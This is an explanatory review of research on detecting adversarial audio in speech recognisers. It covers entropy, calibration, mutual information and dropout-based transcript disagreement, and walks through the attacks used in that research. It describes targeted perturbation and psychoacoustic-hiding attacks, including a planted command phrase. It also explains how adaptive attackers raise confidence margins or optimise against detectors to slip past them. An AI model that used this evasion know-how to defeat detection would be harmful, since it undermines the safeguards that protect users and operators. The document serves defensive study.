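# Transcription confidence scores as a warning sign of adversarial audio in speech recognition

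## Confidence scores and adversarial audio

Many speech recognisers, which turn recorded speech into text, also return a confidence score. This number usually runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely a word or a whole transcript is to be right. Adversarial audio is a recording that someone has deliberately altered so that a recogniser transcribes it wrongly while people still hear the original speech. Since about 2020, researchers have tested whether confidence scores, or the probabilities they are based on, can be used to detect such recordings.

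An attacker can add a quiet, carefully computed noise to a recording so that a speech recogniser transcribes a different word from the one people hear. For example, a customer calling a shop's automated phone line might say "please check my order", but the recogniser writes "please cancel my order" and the shop's software cancels it. A member of staff who played the recording back would hear "check", perhaps with a faint hiss behind the voice. The transcript would look normal, since callers ask to cancel orders every day. Any trace the tampering left inside the recogniser would be in the numbers it computed to produce the word "cancel".

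### From sound to text

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe those computations for DeepSpeech, the recogniser they attacked. Digital audio is a list of numbers, here 16,000 for each second of sound. The software splits the list into fifty frames per second and calculates each frame's energy at different frequencies. A neural network takes the frames in order and produces an output distribution for each one, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probabilities add up to 1. DeepSpeech's tokens are the letters a to z, the space, and a "blank" that stands for no new character.

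Decoding then turns the distributions into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each frame, merges repeats and then drops the blanks, so the frames c, c, blank, a, a, t become "cat". A blank between the two l's in "hello" prevents them from being merged. Beam search follows several candidate sequences at once and keeps the phrase with the highest total probability. It is slower than greedy decoding but usually better.

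Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, writes its text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The probabilities at each step depend on both the audio and the tokens already written. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) examines an English version that chooses among 51,865 tokens at each step. A step covers a fiftieth of a second of audio in DeepSpeech and produces one token in Whisper. In both systems, the transcript contains only the chosen tokens and doesn't show how probable the alternatives were.

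### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out an output distribution is. For a distribution *p* over a vocabulary of *V* tokens,

*H*(*p*) = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*ᵥ ln *p*ᵥ).

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln *V*, when all *V* tokens are equally likely.

Suppose that at the decisive step of the phone call the recogniser can output only four tokens, "cancel", "check", "change" and "close". A customer who wants to cancel and speaks clearly might produce the distribution (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Its entropy is about 0.17 nats, with 0.030 from the leading token and 0.046 from each of the other three. The altered recording might produce (0.55, 0.40, 0.03, 0.02), whose four terms are 0.329, 0.367, 0.105 and 0.078. They add up to about 0.88 nats, out of a possible 1.39.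 Greedy decoding outputs "cancel" both times, but the entropy is about five times as high for the altered recording, and nearly four fifths of it comes from the terms for "cancel" and "check".

The probability of the top token, the simplest confidence score, would also have told these two cases apart. Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other tokens. The distribution (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) has the same top probability as the altered recording but a higher entropy, 1.18 nats, because the other three tokens are equally likely. Dividing entropy by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.88 for the clear customer and 0.37 for the altered recording. Laptev and Ginsburg (2022), in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*, tested this conversion and more elaborate ones. Their best entropy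 scores were up to two times better than the top probability at finding wrong words in one type of recogniser, and up to four times better in another. Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021), in *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition*, had found plain entropy somewhat worse than the top probability on three of four speech collections and about level on the fourth. The ranking therefore differed between the studies, and both examined ordinary recognition errors on unaltered speech.

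Raw entropy values are not comparable between recognisers because the maximum depends on the number of tokens. It is 3.3 nats for DeepSpeech's 28 tokens and 10.9 nats for Whisper's 51,865, so each system needs its own alarm threshold.

### From many steps to one score

DeepSpeech produces 500 probability distributions for ten seconds of speech, one per time step, but an operator deciding whether to trust the recording wants a single number. The usual choices are the mean entropy or confidence over all steps, and the value at the worst step, which is the highest entropy or the lowest confidence.

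Averaging can hide a short uncertain stretch. Suppose 490 of the 500 steps have the entropy of the clear customer, 0.168 nats, and the other ten, a fifth of a second, have the 0.879 of the altered word. The mean rises only to 0.182, a change that a slightly worse line could also cause, while the maximum jumps to 0.879. But one cough or mumbled surname in an innocent call also raises the maximum. If an attacker replaces a whole sentence and disturbs the entire recording, averaging hides little, and the mean is the steadier measure. Researchers have not settled on either. Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, scored each recording by its highest entropy, whereas recent work on detection tends to rely on the mean.

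The same choice comes up when several tokens make up a word. Oneață and colleagues compared the sum, the average and the minimum of the token scores, and the average did significantly worse than the other two. Words with more tokens are more often wrong, and averaging removes the effect of length. The argument for the minimum is that one doubtful token is reason enough to doubt the word. Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) found the same ordering with Whisper's token scores in *Pisets*, a transcription system for Russian lectures and interviews, where the minimum and sum did about equally well and the mean did worse. Neither team was looking for tampering, but the argument about a single doubtful token also applies to a single tampered word.

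Commercial products mix these methods. For one of NVIDIA's decoders, the company's *ASR Advanced Details* defines a word's score as the lowest log probability among its frames and an utterance's score as the mean of its word scores. AssemblyAI's *How are word/transcript level confidence scores calculated?* also defines the transcript score as the average of all the word scores. Google Cloud's *Specify word-level accuracy confidence levels* shows a single score of about 0.97 for the question "how old is the Brooklyn Bridge", and customers can also request word scores. If nine words in a ten-word request score 0.98 and "cancel" scores 0.55, the average is 0.94. A company that sends every call scoring below 0.80 to a person would let this one through if it used the average, but would stop it if it used the lowest word score. NVIDIA's *ASR Language Modeling and Customization* describes an open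 toolkit that lets users choose the mean, minimum, maximum or product, and lists deciding when to ask for human review as one use of the scores.

### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is the agreement between a recogniser's stated confidence and how often its output is correct, and it determines whether a score of 0.94 can be taken literally. According to Huo and colleagues, predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time in a well-calibrated recogniser. A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If 900 words have a confidence of 0.95 and 90% of them are right, and another 100 have a confidence of 0.60 and half are right, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.10 and the error is 0.055.

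A recogniser is overconfident when its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that neural networks were becoming less well calibrated even as their error rates fell. It recommended temperature scaling, a simple fix that divides the network's raw scores by a constant before they become probabilities. With a constant of 2, the clear customer's 0.97 for "cancel" drops to 0.77, but "cancel" still ranks first. Laptev and Ginsburg use a stricter definition for speech, calling a recogniser overconfident if the median probability of its wrong outputs is above 0.9. They describe this as typical of overtrained models.

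Noise makes the problem worse. Huo and colleagues mixed speech-like noise into recordings and found that Whisper was reasonably well calibrated on clean and moderately noisy speech. When the noise was much louder than the voice, 10 to 20% of all tokens were wrong but had a confidence above 0.7. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested nine recognisers, most of them commercial, and found that the scores were only a moderate guide to errors.

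Good calibration does not imply good detection of attacks. Calibration is measured on average over some body of speech, and an attacker picks recordings from outside that body. A recogniser could be perfectly calibrated on a shop's ordinary calls and still give a confidence score of 0.97 to a planted "cancel". Badly calibrated scores can still help detect attacks, however. If every score is inflated by the same amount, altered recordings may still score lower than ordinary ones, and a threshold placed between the two groups will separate them.

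### Attacks on speech recognisers

In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants the transcript to be wrong, while in a targeted attack the attacker chooses a particular false transcript, as with the shop's cancelled order. The difference matters more in speech than in image recognition because a wrong transcript is often harmless. Carlini and Wagner give the example of "test sentence" turning into "test sentense". Qin, Carlini and colleagues likewise set untargeted attacks aside in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) because such attacks often cause only spelling errors.

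Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack was the first to make a neural speech recogniser produce arbitrary sentences from slightly altered recordings. The attack repeatedly makes small changes to the waveform until the recogniser outputs the chosen text, while keeping the changes as quiet as possible. Carlini and Wagner tested it on 100 recordings from a public collection, with ten wrong transcripts chosen for each, and the recogniser produced the exact transcript they had chosen every time. The added noise was on average 31 decibels quieter than the speech, which they compare to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking, though a careful listener could still hear it.

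Psychoacoustic attacks tried to hide that remaining noise. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking, which MP3 compression uses to discard sounds nobody would hear. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the same hearing model to place their changes where the speech masks them, and succeeded in up to 98% of cases against Kaldi, a popular research recogniser. They also asked 22 people to transcribe original and altered recordings. The listeners got 12.59% of the words wrong in the originals and 12.61% in the altered versions, and none of them made out the hidden text. This is good evidence that a person and a recogniser can get different sentences from the same recording, as the phone-line case assumes, although the listeners were not native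 speakers and wore headphones in a soundproofed room. Qin and colleagues combined masking with full-sentence targets and again reported complete success, against a newer recogniser called Lingvo.

Researchers still use both kinds of attack as standard tests. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) ran them against four types of recogniser, including Whisper. The early attackers had full access to the recogniser's internals. Carlini and Wagner, like Schönherr and colleagues, also fed their files directly into the software, and Qin and colleagues went no further than simulating room echoes, so these successes do not establish that an altered recording would survive a real telephone call.

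### Why an attack might lower confidence, and why it might not

Confidence may work as an alarm because the original speech is still in the audio. The added noise is faint, and a person can still hear "check" plainly. The recogniser therefore receives a good deal of evidence for "check" as well as noise designed to produce "cancel". If "cancel" wins only narrowly, the output distribution should give both words high probabilities, as with the 0.55 and 0.40 in the example, and the entropy should rise. A narrow win is more likely because an attacker who wants the noise to stay inaudible has a reason to make it no stronger than necessary.

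Däubener and colleagues describe the same idea as an ideal, in which a model shows high uncertainty if, and only if, its input is abnormal. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, present it as an intuition and suggest a second possible sign of adversarial audio. Neighbouring frames of natural speech overlap and change gradually, so their output distributions should be similar, while added noise may make the distributions change abruptly from one step to the next.

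The "only if" in that ideal is hard to satisfy because background noise, strong accents and unusual names also spread out the probabilities. An entropy threshold can't distinguish a recording that scores low for one of these reasons from an attack. For the hypothesis to hold, transcriptions of altered audio must be more uncertain than those of the difficult but unaltered calls a real phone line receives, which is a much harder test than a comparison with clean studio speech.

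There is also a direct reason to expect the opposite result. A targeted attack raises the probability of the attacker's chosen transcript, and the attacker can keep raising it after that transcript takes a narrow lead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), a study of image classifiers, distinguishes low-confidence adversarial examples, which a model only just assigns to the attacker's class, from high-confidence ones, which it assigns there by a wide margin. The attacker chooses the margin. In Carlini and Wagner's audio work a year later, the basic version of the attack kept strengthening letters that the recogniser already had as the attacker wanted them. A refined version left those letters alone, and the average noise dropped from 31 decibels below the speech to 38 decibels below it. An attacker who accepts somewhat louder noise can therefore get extra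 confidence.

The disagreement is about what causes high entropy. If two conflicting messages in one recording cause it, every attack should show it. It may instead be a by-product of attacks designed to be quiet by people who had no reason to care about confidence, in which case it will disappear as soon as someone has a reason to.

### What the attacker knows

A detector is a rule or classifier that labels an input as suspicious or normal, such as "flag every recording whose mean entropy exceeds 0.35". Any result about a detector depends on what the attacker knew about it, and Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study separates three cases. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and how its owners built it, but does not have a copy of the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the complete detector, including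 its internal parameters. On the shop's phone line, the first attacker would not know that low-scoring calls go to staff, the second would know this but have neither the detector nor its threshold, and the third would have the complete software. An attack that uses knowledge of the detector is called an adaptive attack.

An attacker can know everything about the recogniser and nothing about the detector. Däubener and colleagues, for instance, gave their attacker full access to the recogniser, but the attack made no attempt to keep entropy low. With respect to the detector, this is a zero-knowledge attack, the kind Carlini and Wagner regard as the least a detector should withstand. They defeated all ten of the image detectors they examined, using attacks built for the purpose. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that speech detectors, including those based on entropy, remain vulnerable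 to an attacker with full knowledge.

### How to read a detection result

Three figures recur in the experiments, and two of them depend on the detector's threshold. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags. Suppose five ordinary calls have mean entropies of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 nats, and four altered calls have mean entropies of 0.25, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 nats.

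| Flag calls above | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 nats | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| 0.35 nats | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 0.55 nats | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary calls. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The nine calls form 20 pairs of one altered and one ordinary call. The altered call with 0.25 nats ranks above three ordinary ones, the call with 0.40 above four, and the remaining two above all five. The detector therefore ranks 17 of the 20 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

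The AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it can compare recognisers whose entropies run on different scales. But it also counts performance at thresholds that nobody would use. A phone line can perhaps send one ordinary call in a hundred to a person, and two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of attacks at that false alarm rate. One of the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested caught 70% of the attacks on a collection of colour photographs only by flagging 40% of the normal pictures as well. On the shop's phone line, the same performance would hold up two in five honest callers and still let through three in ten altered recordings.

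## Entropy in a digit recogniser

Däubener and colleagues ran the first direct test of entropy as a sign of adversarial audio, using a speech recogniser limited to spoken digits. They built four versions of it, attacked each one, and compared the entropy of its outputs on altered and ordinary recordings. Entropy separated the two groups almost perfectly. However, the attack often failed to make three of the four versions output the target digits.

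### Four versions of one recogniser

The recogniser combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model, an older statistical model of how sounds follow one another. The network is small, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, and was trained on about 8,000 recordings of digit strings. For each frame of audio, it takes in 39 numbers, 13 that summarise the frequencies present and 26 that describe how they are changing. It returns an output distribution over 95 states, each standing for part of a word's sound, such as the start or end of "seven". The entropy of this distribution can't exceed ln 95, or about 4.55 nats. The hidden Markov model defines which states can follow which, and the recogniser finds the digits by searching for the most probable path through the states.

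The standard version uses a single network with fixed weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other three versions average the output distributions of several networks. A Bayesian neural network learns a range of plausible values for each weight, and Däubener and colleagues drew five sets of weights from these ranges. Monte Carlo dropout runs one trained network repeatedly, with a random selection of its units switched off each time. This method can also produce several transcripts of the same recording. Däubener and colleagues used 100 runs because the recogniser made more mistakes with only five. A deep ensemble consists of separately trained networks, here five, that started from different random weights.

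All four versions recognised ordinary speech well. Word accuracy was 0.994 for the ensemble, 0.991 for the standard network, 0.981 for the Bayesian network and 0.973 for dropout. Word accuracy is the total number of words minus the number of wrong, missing and extra words, divided by the total.

For each attack, the researchers picked a random string of one to five digits as the target. An alignment program, normally used to match a known text to a recording, assigned each digit to a stretch of the audio, which gave every frame a target state. The attack then changed the waveform in small steps towards those states, keeping the size of the change within a fixed limit.

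### A detector that needs no attacks

The detector reduces each recording to one number, the highest entropy of any frame. Däubener and colleagues computed this number for 1,000 benign (unaltered) recordings they had set aside and fitted a normal distribution to the results, which requires only their mean and standard deviation. The detector flags a new recording if its number is improbable under this distribution.

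Suppose the benign recordings have a mean entropy of 1.0 nats and a standard deviation of 0.3. At 1.2 nats the Gaussian curve is at 80% of its peak, so the recording looks normal. At 2.2 nats, four standard deviations above the mean, the curve is at 0.03% of its peak, and any sensible threshold would flag the recording. The threshold would also flag a recording with improbably low entropy, since the curve falls on both sides of the mean.

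This procedure requires no examples of attacks, which is useful because a classifier trained on known attacks can learn their quirks and miss new ones. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave this reason in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* for training their detector only on genuine speech. The detector was built for speaker verification, which checks who is speaking, and had an AUROC of 0.95. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it flagged 11.2% of genuine recordings and missed 11.2% of attacks. A conventional detector also trained only on genuine speech had an error rate 26.2 percentage points higher, so leaving attacks out of the training data doesn't guarantee a good detector.

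Another method fitted only to benign audio uses the recogniser's internal responses. Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, recorded how strongly each unit in a layer responded to several hundred ordinary recordings. For a new recording, they searched for the group of units with the most unusually strong responses. On DeepSpeech, the best layer gave an AUROC of 0.97 on one speech collection and 0.98 on another, but the layer before it gave only 0.16 and 0.04. On Lingvo, the best layer gave 0.755. Akinwande and colleagues fitted the method without attack examples, although Däubener and colleagues criticised it as trained for particular attacks. Finding the best layer did require attack examples, however. The digit experiment is open to a milder form of this objection, because entropy was chosen after four measures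 of uncertainty had been compared on attacks.

### The detection results

Däubener and colleagues tested every version on 1,000 benign and 1,000 adversarial recordings, first with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and then with a stricter one of 0.02. Besides entropy, they tried three measures of disagreement between the averaged networks, which the standard version can't provide. Variance measures how much the networks' probabilities differ from their average. Averaged divergence compares each network's output distribution with that of the next network drawn. Mutual information subtracts the networks' average entropy from the entropy of their averaged output. The table gives the AUROC for each.

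| Version | Limit | Entropy | Mutual information | Variance | Averaged divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.05 | 0.989 | – | – | – |
| Ensemble | 0.05 | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.455 | 0.892 |
| Dropout | 0.05 | 0.978 | 0.498 | 0.637 | 0.443 |
| Bayesian | 0.05 | 0.988 | 0.794 | 0.667 | 0.777 |
| Standard | 0.02 | 0.997 | – | – | – |
| Ensemble | 0.02 | 0.996 | 0.964 | 0.461 | 0.624 |
| Dropout | 0.02 | 0.991 | 0.411 | 0.937 | 0.578 |
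| Bayesian | 0.02 | 0.998 | 0.462 | 0.489 | 0.448 |

Entropy's score never fell below 0.978. The other measures were erratic. Variance scored 0.937 for dropout at the stricter limit but only 0.637 at the looser one, and mutual information scored higher than entropy only once, by 0.003. Because the detector flags values far from the benign mean, a score below 0.5 means the altered recordings' values tended to be closer to that mean than those of benign recordings.

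Even an AUROC of 0.99 can be too low for a phone line that can check only one call in a hundred. If ten of the 1,000 benign recordings look more suspicious than every attack and the other 990 look less suspicious, the AUROC is exactly 0.99. The operator still can't catch any attack without accepting ten false alarms.

### Why mutual information was expected to do better

The poor showing of mutual information went against an argument by Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, a study of image classifiers. They distinguished two sources of uncertainty. An input can be ambiguous in itself, like a handwritten digit that might be a 1 or a 7, and more training data would not settle the matter. Or an input can be unlike anything in the training data, so that the model has no good basis for an answer. Entropy is high in both cases, while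 mutual information is meant to be high only in the second. For *n* networks with output distributions *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and average *p̄*, it is

*I* = *H*(*p̄*) − (*H*(*p*₁) + … + *H*(*p*ₙ)) / *n*.

Suppose four networks process a recording of a mumbled digit, and each gives "five" and "nine" a probability of 0.5. The average prediction is the same, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each network also has this entropy, so the mutual information is zero. Now suppose the networks are confident but disagree, with two giving "five" a probability of 0.99 and the other two giving "nine" a probability of 0.99. The average is still 0.5 for each word, but each network's own entropy is only 0.056 nats, so the mutual information is 0.637 nats.

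Smith and Gal hypothesised that attacks push an input away from the natural data. Networks that agree on ordinary inputs are less likely to agree there, so mutual information should rise. It should stay low for a mumbled word, which would remove many of the false alarms that entropy produces. To illustrate the difference, they blended pairs of handwritten digits. When they averaged the pixels, producing images unlike any in the training data, both measures rose. When they generated a plausible digit halfway between the two, entropy still rose but mutual information stayed roughly level. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits them with popularising this way of splitting uncertainty, now standard for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

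They then attacked a classifier of cat and dog photographs. With dropout, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.73 against the two stronger attacks, while entropy had one of 0.05 to 0.07. Entropy separated altered photographs from normal ones almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction, because the classifier was usually more certain about the altered ones. The attacks had pushed the images well past the point where the label changed.

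Mutual information lost its advantage when Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) corrected several errors in Smith and Gal's code, as they report in *Attacking Bayes*. One error erased most of the detail in the noisy images that formed part of the normal set, so the network had very little uncertainty about them and the attacks stood out by comparison. Another applied a normalising step twice, which weakened the attacks. After the corrections, neither measure detected attacks better than chance. In their own tests on handwritten digits, Feng and colleagues attacked four kinds of Bayesian network without trying to reduce uncertainty. For three of the four, rejecting the most uncertain images removed more clean images than altered ones.

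High entropy is therefore not a general property of adversarial inputs. It may have appeared so reliably in the digit recogniser because a speech attack has to succeed in many frames, whereas an image attack has to change only one label. The detector's score comes from the frame with the highest entropy, so a single frame in which the attack fails or barely succeeds is enough to raise it.

The erratic mutual information scores are harder to explain. One possible cause is the small number of networks. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, showed that mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of networks averaged, which is 1.61 nats for five, and that small samples tend to underestimate it. But the ensemble, with five networks, had the best mutual information scores, while dropout, with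 100 runs, had the worst at both limits. Another possible cause is ambiguous speech, since *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports that existing estimates of mutual information become almost useless when the data are ambiguous. The way the digit experiment combined the frames may also have contributed. Smith and Gal showed mathematically that variance approximates mutual information, yet for the ensemble the two scored 0.455 and 0.993. Däubener and colleagues specify taking the maximum over frames only for entropy.

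### Attacks that missed their target

The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the recogniser's output with the target digits in a separate run of 100 recordings per setting. Word accuracy against the target text reached only 0.4 to 0.7 for the ensemble, dropout and Bayesian versions, even with large perturbations, and was almost 50% higher for the standard version. If each digit independently matched the target 60% of the time, a three-digit target would appear in full only about one time in five. The original digits were equally hard to recover in all four versions, which means many of these attacks damaged the transcript without producing the attacker's target.

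Däubener and Fischer (2022) explain in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* why random networks are harder to attack. An attacker computes the perturbation using one random draw of the network, but the prediction comes from another draw, which has a somewhat different best perturbation. Averaging over more draws normally strengthens the attack, although it can't remove the mismatch. In the digit recogniser, averaging had instead made the original text more likely to return, which Däubener and colleagues attributed to the hidden Markov model's preference for consistent sequences. They therefore computed each attack from a single draw, which made it stronger in their setting.

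These misses matter for the detection results because the 1,000 adversarial recordings included both failed and successful attacks. A failed attack probably leaves some frames with no clearly most likely output, and those frames have high entropy. Smith and Gal did report successful attacks separately. For their weakest attack, with the smaller perturbation, excluding failures cut the AUROC of mutual information from 0.557 to 0.497, which is chance level, though errors in their code affect both figures.

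The standard version provides the best evidence for entropy, since the attack worked best there and the AUROC was still 0.989 and 0.997. Pizarro and colleagues later found raised entropy in attacks that almost always produced the full target text, so failed attacks can't fully explain the rise. They could still explain why entropy scored higher at the stricter perturbation limit in all four versions, although Däubener and colleagues had thought that smaller perturbations might be harder to detect. A strict limit causes more attacks to fail, since accuracy against the target text kept rising until the limit reached about 0.04. It also makes it harder for the attacker to make the target much more probable than the alternatives, which would raise entropy. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

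The experiment also does not separate the effect of tampering from that of noise. The benign recordings had no added background noise, and the researchers did not test random noise as loud as the attack, so some of the entropy may have come from poorer audio. The attack was also not designed to lower entropy. Mutual information would offer little protection against an attack that was, because it can never exceed the entropy of the averaged output.

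The small vocabulary made the task easier too. Few of the ten digits sound alike, so a recogniser's uncertainty on ordinary speech can be very low, and even moderate uncertainty stands out. With a full vocabulary, a recogniser has to distinguish "check" from "cheque", "chuck" and "deck", so ordinary speech would produce many more uncertain frames. Däubener and colleagues named a large-vocabulary recogniser as the next system to test.

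## Disagreement between repeated transcriptions

An uncertain transcript should also change more easily. If "cancel" scores only slightly higher than "check", a small random change to the network may reverse their order, while a word that scores much higher than the alternatives should stay the same. Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin (2020), in *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty*, built a detector on this idea and tested it on DeepSpeech, which spells words letter by letter and so isn't limited to ten digits. The detector transcribes each recording 50 times, with small random changes to the network, and flags it if the transcripts differ too much. It did well against the standard attack and less well against attacks built to withstand disturbance.

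### The image version

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, a study of image classifiers. Like Smith and Gal a year later, they assumed that an attack pushes an image away from the natural data, and that slightly different versions of a network are less likely to agree on such an image. They ran each image through the network 50 times with dropout on and measured how much the output probabilities varied.

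With Carlini and Wagner's image attack, the variation was higher for the attacked image than for the original in 98.5% of handwritten digits and 92.9% of small colour photographs. Feinman and colleagues also made random changes to the same number of pixels, a control that the digit recogniser experiment lacked. The variation was still higher for the attacked images than for these noisy ones in 96.6% of digits and 88.2% of photographs, so noise alone doesn't explain the rise.

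With a different attack, variation rose in 83.4% of the photographs when the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, but in only 4.0% when it continued well past that point. A second measure, of how close an image lay to the training examples, caught most of these cases, and the two measures combined had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on three image collections. Carlini and Wagner defeated this detector later in 2017.

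### From repeated runs to a verdict

Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech was trained with a dropout rate of 0.05, so each unit had a one in twenty chance of being switched off. The rate applied to every layer except the recurrent one, which carries information from frame to frame. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but Jayashankar and colleagues turned it back on and collected 50 transcripts of each recording.

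The transcripts were compared by edit distance, the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete, replace or swap with a neighbour to turn one text into another. The transcript with the smallest total distance to all the others, called the medoid, served as the reference. Its distances to the other transcripts showed how much the runs disagreed.

Suppose four runs on the altered phone call produce "cancel my order", "cancel my older", "check my order" and "cancel order". The table gives the edit distance for each pair.

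| Transcript | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: cancel my order | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Run 2: cancel my older | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Run 3: check my order | 4 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Run 4: cancel order | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 13 |

The first transcript has the lowest total, so it is the medoid. The distances from it are 0, 1, 4 and 3, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 2.5. Audio from a customer who really wants to cancel might produce "cancel my order" three times and "cancel my older" once. The distances from the medoid are then 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.19.

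The best classifier used the first four moments of the distances. The first two are the mean and the variance, the third describes how lopsided the distances are, and the fourth emphasizes extreme values. In the altered call, the distances lie symmetrically around 2, so the third moment is 0, and the fourth is 8.5. A linear support vector machine multiplies each of the four numbers by a learned weight, adds the results and flags the recording if the sum passes a threshold.

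Jayashankar and colleagues also tried a single threshold on the mean, a classifier that used all the distances, and a version closer to Feinman's that compared DeepSpeech's output probabilities instead of its text. The four-moment classifier on the transcripts had the best accuracy across all the attacks.

### Results on four attacks

The experiments used 500 random clips of about five seconds from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of volunteers' recordings. The classifier trained on 70% of the data, and the other 30% served as the test. Every attack had the same target, "okay google unlock phone and delete files". Jayashankar and colleagues reported these accuracies for the four-moment classifier:

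| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard (Carlini and Wagner) | 96.5% |
| Robust to dropout | 88.5% |
| Robust to noise reduction | 88.5% |
| Nearly inaudible | 92.0% |

Accuracy here is the share of all recordings, original and altered, that the classifier labelled correctly. It doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. If the error rate were the same for original and altered recordings, the best result would mean 35 false alarms per 1,000 ordinary calls and the worst 115, while the shop's phone line can handle about ten.

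To build the dropout-robust attack, the researchers optimised the noise with dropout running at 0.05, so that DeepSpeech would still output the target phrase. A detector using the same rate no longer worked, so they raised its rate to 0.1. They couldn't produce successful attacks at rates above 0.05, probably because DeepSpeech had been trained at 0.05. The 88.5% was therefore measured on attacks optimised for a lower dropout rate than the detector's. It doesn't cover attacks optimised directly to keep the 50 transcripts alike.

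The second robust attack was designed to survive noise-reduction software, which estimates the background noise and subtracts it. This software stops the standard attack from producing its target phrase, so the researchers included the subtraction step in the optimisation. An attack that must survive one kind of disturbance probably needs a wider margin over the original words, which would also help it survive dropout. That would explain why both robust attacks were harder to detect. The nearly inaudible attack was a version of Qin and colleagues' masking method, rebuilt for DeepSpeech.

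The accuracies may not hold for other attacks because they come from a single target phrase. That phrase is 41 characters long and has little in common with the sentences in the clips, so a run that reverts to the original speech can change dozens of characters. On the shop's phone line, reverting from "cancel" to "check" reverses the meaning but changes only four characters, hardly more than a mumbled surname would.

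### The comparison with entropy

In a preliminary comparison on the standard attack, disagreement performed better than entropy, with an accuracy of 96.5% against 90.5% and an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.81. If the test set contained 150 original clips and 150 altered ones, the difference in accuracy is 18 recordings.

The comparison doesn't establish that disagreement is the better signal, because the entropy classifier had one input and one threshold, while the disagreement classifier had four inputs with learned weights. The researchers' slides also describe the entropy classifier's input as the entropy of the "uncertainty distributions" obtained from the repeated runs. This differs from the measure used by Däubener and colleagues, who scored each recording by its highest frame entropy.

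The accuracies and AUROCs are also hard to reconcile. With equal numbers of original and altered clips, an accuracy of 96.5% means that the miss rate and the false positive rate add up to 7%. A detector can rank a random pair of one altered and one original clip in the wrong order only if it misses the altered clip or flags the original, so the AUROC should be at least 0.93, but the reported value is 0.92. Unequal groups or separate test runs could explain the gap, but the figures are too rough to support fine comparisons.

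In the digit recogniser experiment, by contrast, entropy detected attacks far better than mutual information between dropout runs did. The two experiments measured disagreement differently, since mutual information compares probabilities frame by frame, while edit distance registers only changes in the transcript. Jayashankar and colleagues also trained their classifier on attacks, whereas the digit detector used only ordinary recordings.

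### Disagreement on ordinary speech

Transcripts also disagree when a recogniser is given speech unlike its training data. Khurana, Moritz and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Driven Self-Training*, used almost the same measure when adapting a recogniser to new kinds of speech. They first trained it on newspaper texts read aloud, then on its own transcripts of the new speech. To exclude bad transcripts, they compared each normal transcript with three made under dropout and rejected it if any of the three differed too much.

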